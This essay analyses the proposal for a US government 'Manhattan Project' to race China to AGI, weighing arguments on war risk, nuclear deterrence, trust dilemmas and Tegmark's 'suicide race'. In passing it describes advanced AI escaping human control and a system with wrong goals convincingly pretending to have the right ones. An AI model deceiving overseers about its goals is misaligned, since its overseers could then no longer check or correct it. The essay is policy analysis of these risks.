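# The case against building a Manhattan Project for AGI

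## What was proposed, and what its opponents reject

The proposed "Manhattan Project for AGI" would have the United States government fund and direct a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The proposal reached Congress in November 2024, when a commission that advises it on China made an AGI programme its first recommendation. Some critics have asked how to supervise such a project, while others think that nobody should build it, however good the supervision.

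The US Army ran the original Manhattan Project in secret from 1942 to 1946, with the single purpose of making an atomic bomb. It cost about $2 billion at the time. More than 100,000 people worked on it at its peak. Most of them did not know what the work was for, and neither did most of the members of Congress who voted to fund it. Companies did a lot of the building (DuPont ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State), but the government owned the plants and was the only customer. The project was driven by the fear that Germany would get a bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence officers had learned that Germany was nowhere close, but the Army continued the project.

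### The Commission's recommendation

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects national security. The commission has twelve members, and its recommendations are not binding. All twelve approved the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which makes 32 recommendations and marks ten as the most important. The first of these ten is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

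Under the proposal, Congress would authorise and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two levels that give defence orders priority at American suppliers. A supplier must fill DX orders before all others.

The recommendation contains no budget, deadline or lead agency, and nothing about safety or who would control the result. Even the goal is a little unclear. The commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is the usual meaning, but add that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to ASI. *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC working paper on China's open AI models, still cites this definition.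 The difference between AGI and ASI matters because the military case for racing depends almost entirely on ASI.

The evidence for a race was also thin. The chapter behind the recommendation, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), finds that the United States leads in AI models and total computing power, that it and like-minded countries have the advantage in advanced chips, and that China is having "mixed success". None of the chapter's key findings concerns a Chinese attempt to build AGI. On the day of publication, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

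Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume it could be surprised at any time by how far China had got, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. This precautionary argument doesn't depend on a known Chinese programme, but it would justify racing against any capable rival at any time, including one that wasn't racing.

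Kuiken also told Axios that he envisaged contracts with AI companies, with the details left to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry. When the interviewer asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were risks to confront along the way. The first half of that reply is about who owns the system, not whether anyone would be able to control it.

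### Why advocates want to race

The commissioners gave little of the reasoning behind their proposal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the fullest version in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He argues that if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, AGI is plausible by 2027. Companies could then run a vast number of copies as AI researchers, and those copies might make a decade of progress in a year or less, taking them from AGI to ASI. Whoever has ASI would then get decades' worth of new military technology in a very short time.

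Aschenbrenner illustrated the value of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with perhaps twenty or thirty years' advantage in technology destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost only a few hundred people. He thought ASI could create an even larger lead, enough to defeat nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would disable them, and missile defences would stop any remaining missiles. This would be a *decisive military advantage*, meaning that no rival, even a nuclear power, could deter or resist the state that held it. On this view, a gap of a year or two between the United States and China could decide which of them runs the world.

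On that basis he argued for a state project, saying that AI companies could not keep their models safe from Chinese spies and that no startup should be in charge of the most powerful weapon ever made. He expected the government to step in by 2027 or 2028, probably through a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors. He also defended racing on safety grounds, because a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would give a country time to spend some months making its systems safe.

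The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim about nuclear weapons, which rests on a list of imagined technologies and a comparison with a war against a much weaker state. But opponents of the project don't generally attack that claim. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the military premise and argue that it is a reason not to race.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a milder case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use the lead to achieve military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with any country willing to support its aims. Amodei hoped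 that more and more countries would accept, until even the worst adversaries were better off joining than holding out.

Amodei's plan involves several governments and allows private companies to build the AI, so it is not a Manhattan Project. But it shares the assumption that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on, that the right side can build powerful AI first and remain in control of it. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, objected to that assumption.

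### What has happened since

The US appears to have no programme to acquire AGI, at least publicly. The programme people most often mistake for one is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but does not use the term AGI.

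The order sets up a programme for using AI in science. The Department of Energy is to build a platform that joins its supercomputers, federal scientific datasets and automated laboratories. Researchers will use it to train models for particular scientific fields and to run AI agents that test hypotheses. The order gave the secretary of energy 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform, in areas such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

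The money was awarded through an open competition across dozens of fields, which is close to the opposite of the 1940s model of one secret project with one goal. Federal agencies committed over $5 billion to 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) that universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. More than 5,000 teams had applied.

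| | Manhattan Project | Commission's proposal (2024) | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | AGI, ahead of China | Faster science, with AI as the tool |
| Who does the work | The Army and its contractors | AI, cloud and data-centre companies under contract | Mostly universities and national laboratories |
| Status | Ended in 1946 | No known programme | Running since November 2025 |

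Genesis still has some relevance because the order calls for computing "capable of supporting large-scale model training" under federal security rules. That computing would help a later president who wanted an AGI project, but nothing in the order suggests that this is its purpose.

A change in official vocabulary has made this harder to follow. In September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now carries the slogan that America is in a race for Super Intelligence. It lists Genesis under "SI-for-Science" and has a page on teaching "SI literacy" in schools. The official term therefore covers AI that already exists, so an American "race for Super Intelligence" isn't necessarily a race for ASI.

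It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, will coordinate policy or build AI itself. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Trump Announces Formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), described its task as ensuring American leadership in AI development. When the administration presented the September order and an accord with industry, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. This approach suggests a coordinating role, since a government content to let companies build AI has less need of its own project.

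The Commission has since moved on to other priorities. In 2025 its top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. It also called for a large national effort on quantum technology, and its statement on this, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), mentions AI in parentheses. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then vice chair, told Reuters that a national data strategy was the Commission's most important recommendation, as the Chinese outlet 观察者网 (Guancha) relayed in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026).

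The Commission's newest report came out on 18 November 2026. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, describes proposals for security reviews of Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) when Americans use them for sensitive purposes. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that the sales don't use up capacity the United States needs. The summary does not mention an AGI programme. The Commission picks new subjects every year, so it may not have changed its mind, but it has evidently not spent the two years since 2024 campaigning for the idea.

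### The trouble with the comparison

The phrase "Manhattan Project" has caught on more than the proposal has. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (Malmgren, 2026) uses the name to praise Genesis. Two critics writing in autumn 2026 think the comparison itself is misleading.

Rebecca Gibbons, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Releasing an AI model has no nuclear parallel, because the harm comes later and indirectly, through what large numbers of strangers choose to do with the model, whereas a president who orders a nuclear strike kills people directly, within the hour. Gibbons accepts one part of the analogy, the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. American presidents can launch nuclear weapons on their own authority,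 and the heads of AI companies decide more or less alone what to release. She is writing about those executives, but the point applies at least as well to a state project, which would give the president control over releasing AI models as well as launching nuclear weapons.

The historian Adam Tooze objects on different grounds in a *Financial Times* column, which the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026) ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"). He notes that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that danger on the scale now discussed for AI arrived only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. His main point is that the Manhattan Project was government industrial policy at its purest and began the age of state-funded big science, while AI came out of private firms, from the technology and commercial logic behind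 search engines and advertising. Those firms first funded it with their own cash and now increasingly rely on Wall Street. The people in charge, he argues, are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, so when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential risk and ask for regulation of the pace of development, many listeners suspect a sales pitch.

If Tooze is right, an American AGI project could not start from scratch. It would have to hire, merge or take over companies that already have the staff, chips and models, along with investors who expect a return. That makes the proposal much messier than its name suggests, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong. An advocate could argue from the same facts that perhaps the government should take charge, if the alternative is a handful of executives with conflicts of interest. Aschenbrenner said something close to this.

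### Whether to build it at all

So the case against the project has to rest on something other than a bad analogy. It also has to be kept separate from the question of accountability, which concerns who approves each training run, what Congress gets to see, and what stops a president from misusing the result. Plans to nationalize AI companies raise the same problems. Good answers would be useful, but they would leave most of the opponents' objections unanswered. China would still see an American race for ASI, and review by an inspector general would not make the resulting system easier to control.

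The opponents have three main arguments. First, if ASI would bring a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to stop the United States from getting it, by sabotage or by war, so the race defeats its own purpose. Second, nobody knows how to control the systems the race is meant to produce, so the country that builds them first could lose along with everyone else. Third, if the project succeeded and its makers kept control, a very small group of people would hold power over the rest.

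## The Manhattan Trap: how the reasons for racing count against it

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), published a month after the Commission's report, is the fullest argument that the race defeats its own purpose. It doesn't try to prove the racers' assumptions about how near ASI is and how powerful it would be, but grants them and argues from there. Philosophers call this an internal critique. Advocates of racing can't answer it by appealing to uncertainty about ASI, because they have already taken a view. But the critique doesn't apply to anyone who wants to race for a different reason.

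The first assumption is that ASI would give a decisive military advantage to the state that built it first. For this to be true, progress near the end of development would have to be very fast, because rivals could match gradual improvement with projects of their own. ASI would also have to be able to defeat a nuclear arsenal, as Aschenbrenner thought it could.

The second assumption is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. Advocates of racing also rely on this assumption. They say the United States must build ASI to protect itself from China, not to rule the world. And China would have no motive to build ASI if it didn't know what ASI could do.

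Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions: war, loss of control of ASI and, for a country that escapes both, a concentration of power that its democracy might not survive.

### Why a rival would attack

Nuclear deterrence works because no attacker can be sure of destroying all of the other side's weapons. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but it isn't willing to lose a major city to do it. An ASI that gave a decisive advantage would remove this protection, so China and Russia would have good reason to see an American ASI project as a threat to their existence. They would also have to act before the project was finished, because afterwards they couldn't stop it.

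A rival government that expected permanent defeat might attack the United States and gamble that the war would stay limited, though it would normally consider the risk far too great. An all-out attack would be suicidal, but the rival could instead go after data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or, at the extreme, tactical nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect rivals to interfere, starting with quieter methods. Spies would find out what to target. Insiders or hackers could then tamper with the training so that the finished system performed badly, much as the Stuxnet worm secretly damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Open attack would come last, and a data centre above ground currently has no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying the data centres would push the project's cost into the hundreds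 of billions of dollars. The possibility of sabotage makes the general argument more believable, because a rival would have options between doing nothing and starting a war. It also makes war less likely, at least as long as the sabotage works.

Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which a country could build ASI without a serious risk of war, and they reject all three:

- *Its rivals haven't noticed what ASI could do.* But then they aren't racing, so the country has no reason to race either.
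- *It can hide how close it is.* But a project of this size would show up in electricity use, construction, supply chains and the activities of researchers.
- *Its rivals think they can win.* But they would only think so in a close race, with each side putting almost everything into speed. The lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to spend on safety would be gone.

"The Manhattan Trap" rejects the first condition a little too quickly. A government could race now because it expects its rivals to recognize AGI's importance later, and they would be easiest to beat before they do. But China would probably notice a Manhattan Project approved by Congress.

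Secrecy creates a further dilemma. If spies can steal the project's work, rivals keep up and the lead disappears, but if they can't, rivals have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think perfect security is impossible, since even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Very strict security could also put off talented researchers, and concentrating the work in one place would give an enemy a single target. A project that leaked slowly might stay a few months ahead while its rivals remained hopeful enough not to attack. But leaking just the right amount would be hard, and a few months is a much smaller lead than the racers promise.

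### What the war games add

Katzke and Futerman support their prediction with evidence from a war game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments, such as the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research effort among future AI technologies. Teams can keep their moves secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", a category that includes AGI, and a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

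In "quite a few games" the side in second place attacked the leader to keep it from succeeding. In a few games someone used nuclear weapons. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one usually cheated. No team delayed deployment over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

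This is weak evidence about how often real governments would attack. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote up their own impressions, and they had documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They give no count of the attacks. Their main example of an attack by a runner-up is a cyber operation, so Katzke and Futerman seem to exaggerate a little when they write that runners-up regularly engage in "direct military conflict". Many of the players already worked on AI or were training to, and most were Americans or Europeans, who had to guess how Chinese leaders would think. The players also knew that the game was about to end, and they didn't have to live with the consequences.

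The games do show that informed people, playing under these rules, found the argument for attacking persuasive. The safety result is perhaps more telling, because players who knew about the risks of AI should have been more willing than most people to wait, and they still didn't. However, it is easier to take risks in a dice game than when real lives are at stake.

### Could ASI defeat nuclear weapons?

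The political scientist James Fearon thinks ASI probably couldn't overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation collection, he argues that ASI would have to either destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop practically everything the rival launched.

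The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the plan in advance, so even a superintelligent planner couldn't reliably estimate the odds. The defender could also keep making the strike harder by building decoys, moving its forces at random, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or putting missile submarines in a large lake where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a warhead smuggled into the country.

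Fearon thinks that the chance of decisive new weapons is too low to justify either an intensive arms race or preemptive attacks. If he is right, that removes the main reason to race and rivals' main reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war would then fail, but their conclusion against racing would still hold.

But a government that wrongly expects its deterrent to fail may attack anyway, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection. Advocates of an American project have said publicly that ASI could neutralise nuclear weapons. Chinese planners might well believe them, and Fearon's technical objections would then prevent a war only if they convinced Chinese leaders.

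Sarah Kreps, another contributor, argues that moving faster could make the world more stable. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend, and that faster progress would shorten it. She compares this period to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI might then help leaders forecast how a crisis would develop and avoid misreading each other.

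Kreps's argument gives little support to a Manhattan Project. She assumes that governments can observe each other's progress, for example through published test results and how much computing each side uses, and she warns against treating AGI as a secret weapon. If ASI were decisive, this openness could be dangerous, because a rival could see when it was running out of time to attack. She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, writing alongside her, expected AI to be better and cheaper than people at almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027. On his timetable, the uncertain period is short anyway, so speeding up gains very little.

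### Why a decisive advantage is hard to control

A project that avoided war would still have to control the AGI it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own assumption makes failure to control it both worse and more likely, though they don't estimate how likely.

The military reason for racing counts against it, because a system that can defeat China's armed forces can probably defeat America's too. If people lost control of the system, the country that built it would be in as much danger as any other.

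The argument that failure is more likely starts with what an ASI would need to do to give a decisive advantage. It would have to beat today's armies and every other advanced AI system, including those of rivals only slightly behind. A lead that large probably requires a sudden jump in capabilities, for example if AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. The methods engineers had used to control one system might then fail on a far more capable successor, and they would have very little time to invent new ones. Slower progress would give them more time, but it would also let rivals catch up, so it probably wouldn't produce a decisive advantage. A race also gives each side a reason to move people and computers from safety research to making systems more capable.

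AI companies already show some signs of this pressure. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies had sometimes held new models back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks. He accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change.

Aschenbrenner has a reasonable answer to the argument about time. If AI systems can do years of research in months, some of them could work on safety. Katzke and Futerman don't really address this. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, take automated safety research seriously and ask which problems to prepare for it. But they also warn that an advanced system with the wrong goals could convincingly pretend to have the right ones. A project might then give its safety research to a system that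 itself needed checking.

### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

Katzke and Futerman's one numerical example favours building. In it, the United States is about to build ASI and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A state that cares only about its own survival counts these outcomes as equally bad, so it builds because 10% is lower than 20%, even though it is taking a 10% risk with the survival of humanity.

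The example leaves out war and a seizure of power at home, and the paper has no figures for either. Suppose, for illustration, that building ASI carries an 8% risk of war and a 5% risk that someone uses it to seize power in the United States. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three disasters is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 79%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 21%, slightly more than 20%, so the state should now hold back.

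It doesn't take much to reverse the result again:

| Illustrative assumptions | Risk if the US builds | Risk if it holds back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control only (the paper's example) | 10% | 20% | Build |
| Adding war (8%) and a seizure of power (5%) | 21% | 20% | Hold back |
| The same, but with a 6% risk of war | 19.6% | 20% | Build |
| The same, but ignoring a seizure of power | 17% | 20% | Build |
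| The same, but counting war as half as bad | 18% | 20% | Build |
| Loss of control only, with China 5% likely to build | 10% | 5% | Hold back |

Nobody can estimate these risks to within a couple of percentage points. There are also principled reasons for some of the changes. A limited war over data centres would be terrible, but most states would survive it. A state would also survive a coup, and the leaders who make the decision might expect to gain power themselves.

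The last row matters most because it shows that if the United States were fairly confident that China would hold back, the original 10% risk alone would be enough to make building a mistake. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to race.

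### What the argument leaves out

A country might want AGI to make itself richer. Katzke and Futerman treat this motive separately because the argument about decisive advantage doesn't apply to it. A country could benefit by spreading AGI through its economy without being the first to develop it, and several specialised systems might provide the same benefits. Katzke and Futerman think the United States can keep a general lead in technology without racing to ASI.

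In practice the two may be hard to separate. Even without a Manhattan Project, companies would keep making AI more capable because customers pay for it, and this could lead to ASI without any government deciding to race.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, compare a US national project with other possible futures, including roughly the present one. They don't grant the racers' assumptions. Their list of ways the project could fail has seven entries:

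1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The race leads to war.
4. Hardware or software limits stop progress.
5. The AI has the wrong goals, and people lose control of it.
6. ASI brings no decisive advantage, for example because it can't prevent nuclear retaliation.
7. Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or political limits keep the government from using it as planned.

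This test is harder to pass than the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, because the project must also get past technical limits and nuclear deterrence, which that paper assumes it can. Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of each future as follows, where "lock-in" means a lasting bad outcome such as a permanent dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
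| Light regulation, roughly as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Barnett and Scher judge that, compared with light regulation, a national project reduces only the danger of misuse. It increases the dangers of war and lock-in, and leaves the danger of loss of control just as high. They consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds ASI soon, and a more optimistic reader would rate that danger lower. But the higher rating for war doesn't depend on their pessimism about control, because it comes from how other countries would react to a government openly seeking dominance.

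The Manhattan Trap acknowledges some advantages of a national project. The project could apply the same safeguards everywhere, and a government that later wanted to halt AI development would have fewer developers to stop. The paper also suggests that the people running the project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous and start enforcing a halt instead. That seems optimistic, given that the original Manhattan Project carried on after the main reason for it had gone.

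### Is China racing?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also warn of three risks. They share the concerns about war and loss of control in *The Manhattan Trap*, but replace concentration of power at home, which they mention only briefly, with the risk that the United States could start a race and lose it. *The Manhattan Trap* is mostly about what would happen to a country on its way to winning.

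Rendall and colleagues are also less sure that a rival would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacks might not destroy a rival's programme. It is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over what looks like harmless research, though they think this could change if an AI system were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also worry that a race could lead to war less directly, by giving leaders less time to think in a crisis, making the balance of power harder to judge, or escalating a confrontation over Taiwan. Even unjustified fears of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack, so Fearon's argument is only partly reassuring.

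They criticise Fearon more directly for asking how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. They reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, yet biological warfare became a real danger. The reply makes a good point about superintelligence, but it is a little unfair to Fearon, who wrote that he had no considered view on whether AI systems could themselves become a threat.

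Rendall and colleagues find little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. In public, at least, it doesn't talk or behave as if it were trying to get there before the United States, and they see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those people probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in the result. American policy hasn't been consistent with an all-out race either, since the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

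Most of this evidence is about what China does in public, and China could also have a secret programme. However, anyone who thinks the United States couldn't hide an ASI project should expect China to have trouble hiding one too.

If China isn't trying to build ASI, the 20% in the numerical example is probably too high, and the United States has less reason to build. But the risk of war may also be lower, since leaders who don't take ASI seriously are unlikely to fight over it. If the United States openly declared a race, it could raise both risks by convincing the Chinese government that ASI matters as much as advocates of racing say.

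## Whether rivals can hold back: Tegmark's suicide race and the trust dilemma

Even if China isn't racing to ASI today, the United States can't be sure that it won't start. Advocates of a Manhattan Project see this as a reason to reach ASI first. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, thinks reaching it first would be no better than coming second. He argued this in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). A month later he applied the argument to the Commission's report in a statement, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024).

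### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark calls the race to AGI a *suicide race*, in which both sides lose massively if either one builds it. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone has worked out how to control it. His argument doesn't depend on the exact date, because AGI in 2045 would be just as dangerous if nobody could control it by then.

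Tegmark sees two ways to make a smarter-than-human system safe. Engineers could control it, for example with mathematical proofs about what it can and can't do. Or they could "align" it, which means giving it goals that fit humanity's interests and making sure it keeps them as it improves itself. He thinks most of what companies call alignment is much narrower, training a language model not to say bad things without preventing it from having bad goals. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Researchers can't yet measure a language model's goals, or even define them properly. Tegmark also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun.

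In the November statement he added that a race would give each side a reason to hand more decisions to its AI. The country that "won" could then have an uncontrollable AI running its financial and nuclear systems.

This argument requires only that Chinese leaders want to survive, even if they are neither kind nor honest. An AGI that nobody controls would take power from them as surely as from the Americans, so Tegmark expects each country to hold back for its own sake. But both governments also have to believe they would lose control, and he overstates how settled that question is. Tegmark wrote that the world's leading experts agree there is no way to predict or control AGI, whereas Katzke and Futerman, who also oppose the race, say experts are divided on how hard control would be. He also accused the Commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable.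 The recommendation doesn't discuss safety at all, which is a serious omission but hardly fraud.

### Tool AI

Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with *tool AI*, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. His examples include AI for medical research, self-driving cars and cleaner energy. He also counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their technology.

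Under Tegmark's plan, each country would set AI safety standards for its own benefit, as countries already do for other dangerous products. In the United States, for example, a company can't sell a drug or an aeroplane until the product meets federal safety standards, which are stricter where the potential harm is greater. AGI would fail such standards for now, so it would have to wait until a developer could show that it was controllable.

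Developers would have to show with numbers that they can control AGI. Tegmark notes that regulators require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001% per hour and a reactor's meltdown risk to be below 0.0001% per year. Safety rules also cover the development stage of work that could cause a catastrophe before anything goes on sale, such as engineering viruses that could start a pandemic, and he puts potentially uncontrollable AGI in the same category. Companies would then have a strong commercial reason to work on control, since they couldn't profit from AGI without it.

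Once the United States and China have both adopted standards, Tegmark expects them to coordinate and to press other countries to follow, so that companies can't move somewhere with weaker rules. National standards can't protect a country on their own, because in a suicide race a country that holds back still loses if somebody else finishes.

The main difficulty is defining tool AI. If it is whatever AI people can control, then "build tool AI" comes close to meaning "build AI safely", and regulators still have to decide which systems qualify. A program that only predicts protein shapes clearly qualifies, but a general-purpose assistant that writes software and works alone for hours is much harder to classify. Nobody can offer a one-in-a-million guarantee for such an assistant, so a strict regulator would have to ban products that many people already use, while a lenient one would let companies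 approach AGI a step at a time. Somebody could also use a controllable assistant to help build an uncontrollable system. Tegmark's claim that AGI would add little to what tool AI can do depends on which systems regulators count as tool AI.

FLI has since become more direct. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. In September 2026 FLI welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but also wanted practical measures. Its policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). Brakel was responding to what companies were already doing, whereas Tegmark's 2024 statement was about a government project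 that didn't exist yet.

### The payoffs

Katzke and Futerman don't assume that ASI would escape control. In their trust dilemma, they give each country a score of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

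If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each country does best by copying the other, which makes this a trust dilemma. Both mutual restraint and mutual racing are stable, because neither side gains by switching alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so only the race is stable.

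Read in the usual order, with the row player's score first, the table printed in *The Manhattan Trap* gives a country 10 or 2 for holding back and 0 or 1 for racing. Restraint would then be best whatever the rival does, so there would be no dilemma. But Katzke and Futerman write that a country should race if its rival does, so the table almost certainly swaps the 0 and the 2 by mistake.

A government has to choose without knowing what its rival will do. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The government should hold back if

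10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9.

So it needs only about an 11% chance that its rival will hold back. This threshold depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If that score is 9 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 50%. If it is above 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| Score for racing alone | Score for holding back alone | Hold back if the chance that the rival does is above |
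|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 9.5 | 0 | 67% |
| 12 | 0 | Never worth holding back |
| 2 | −8 | 53% |

Katzke and Futerman say that the necessary level of trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. That is true if the other scores stay the same, but the necessary level of trust differs greatly across the first four rows of the table, even though the gap is 10 against 1 in all of them.

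The dispute is over how much a country gains by racing while its rival holds back. Advocates of a Manhattan Project must think it gains more than it would from mutual restraint, or else that China is very unlikely to hold back. Tegmark thinks racing alone is about as bad as losing. In a pure suicide race, every outcome except mutual restraint scores 0, so a government never gains by racing and doesn't need to trust its rival. This is why he can start with national standards, while for Katzke and Futerman, restraint requires each side to have some confidence in the other.

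The score depends on both the risk of losing control and the value of winning. Suppose a government scores victory with ASI under control at 20, mutual restraint at 10, and loss of control at 0. Leaving war aside, racing alone is then better than mutual restraint if the chance of losing control is below 50%. If the government values victory at only 12, restraint is better whenever that chance is above 17%. Two people can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

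### Checking on the other side

A government could try to build trust by publicly promising to hold back. Breaking the promise would damage its reputation, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Verification changes what each side believes about the other without changing the payoffs.

Verification wouldn't have to be very good if the threshold were 11%. Suppose a government thinks there is only a 20% chance that its rival will keep an agreement, and that inspectors would catch half of all violations and never raise a false alarm. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that the rival is complying rises to one in three. That is well above 11% but short of a 50% threshold, which would require inspectors to catch three-quarters of violations.

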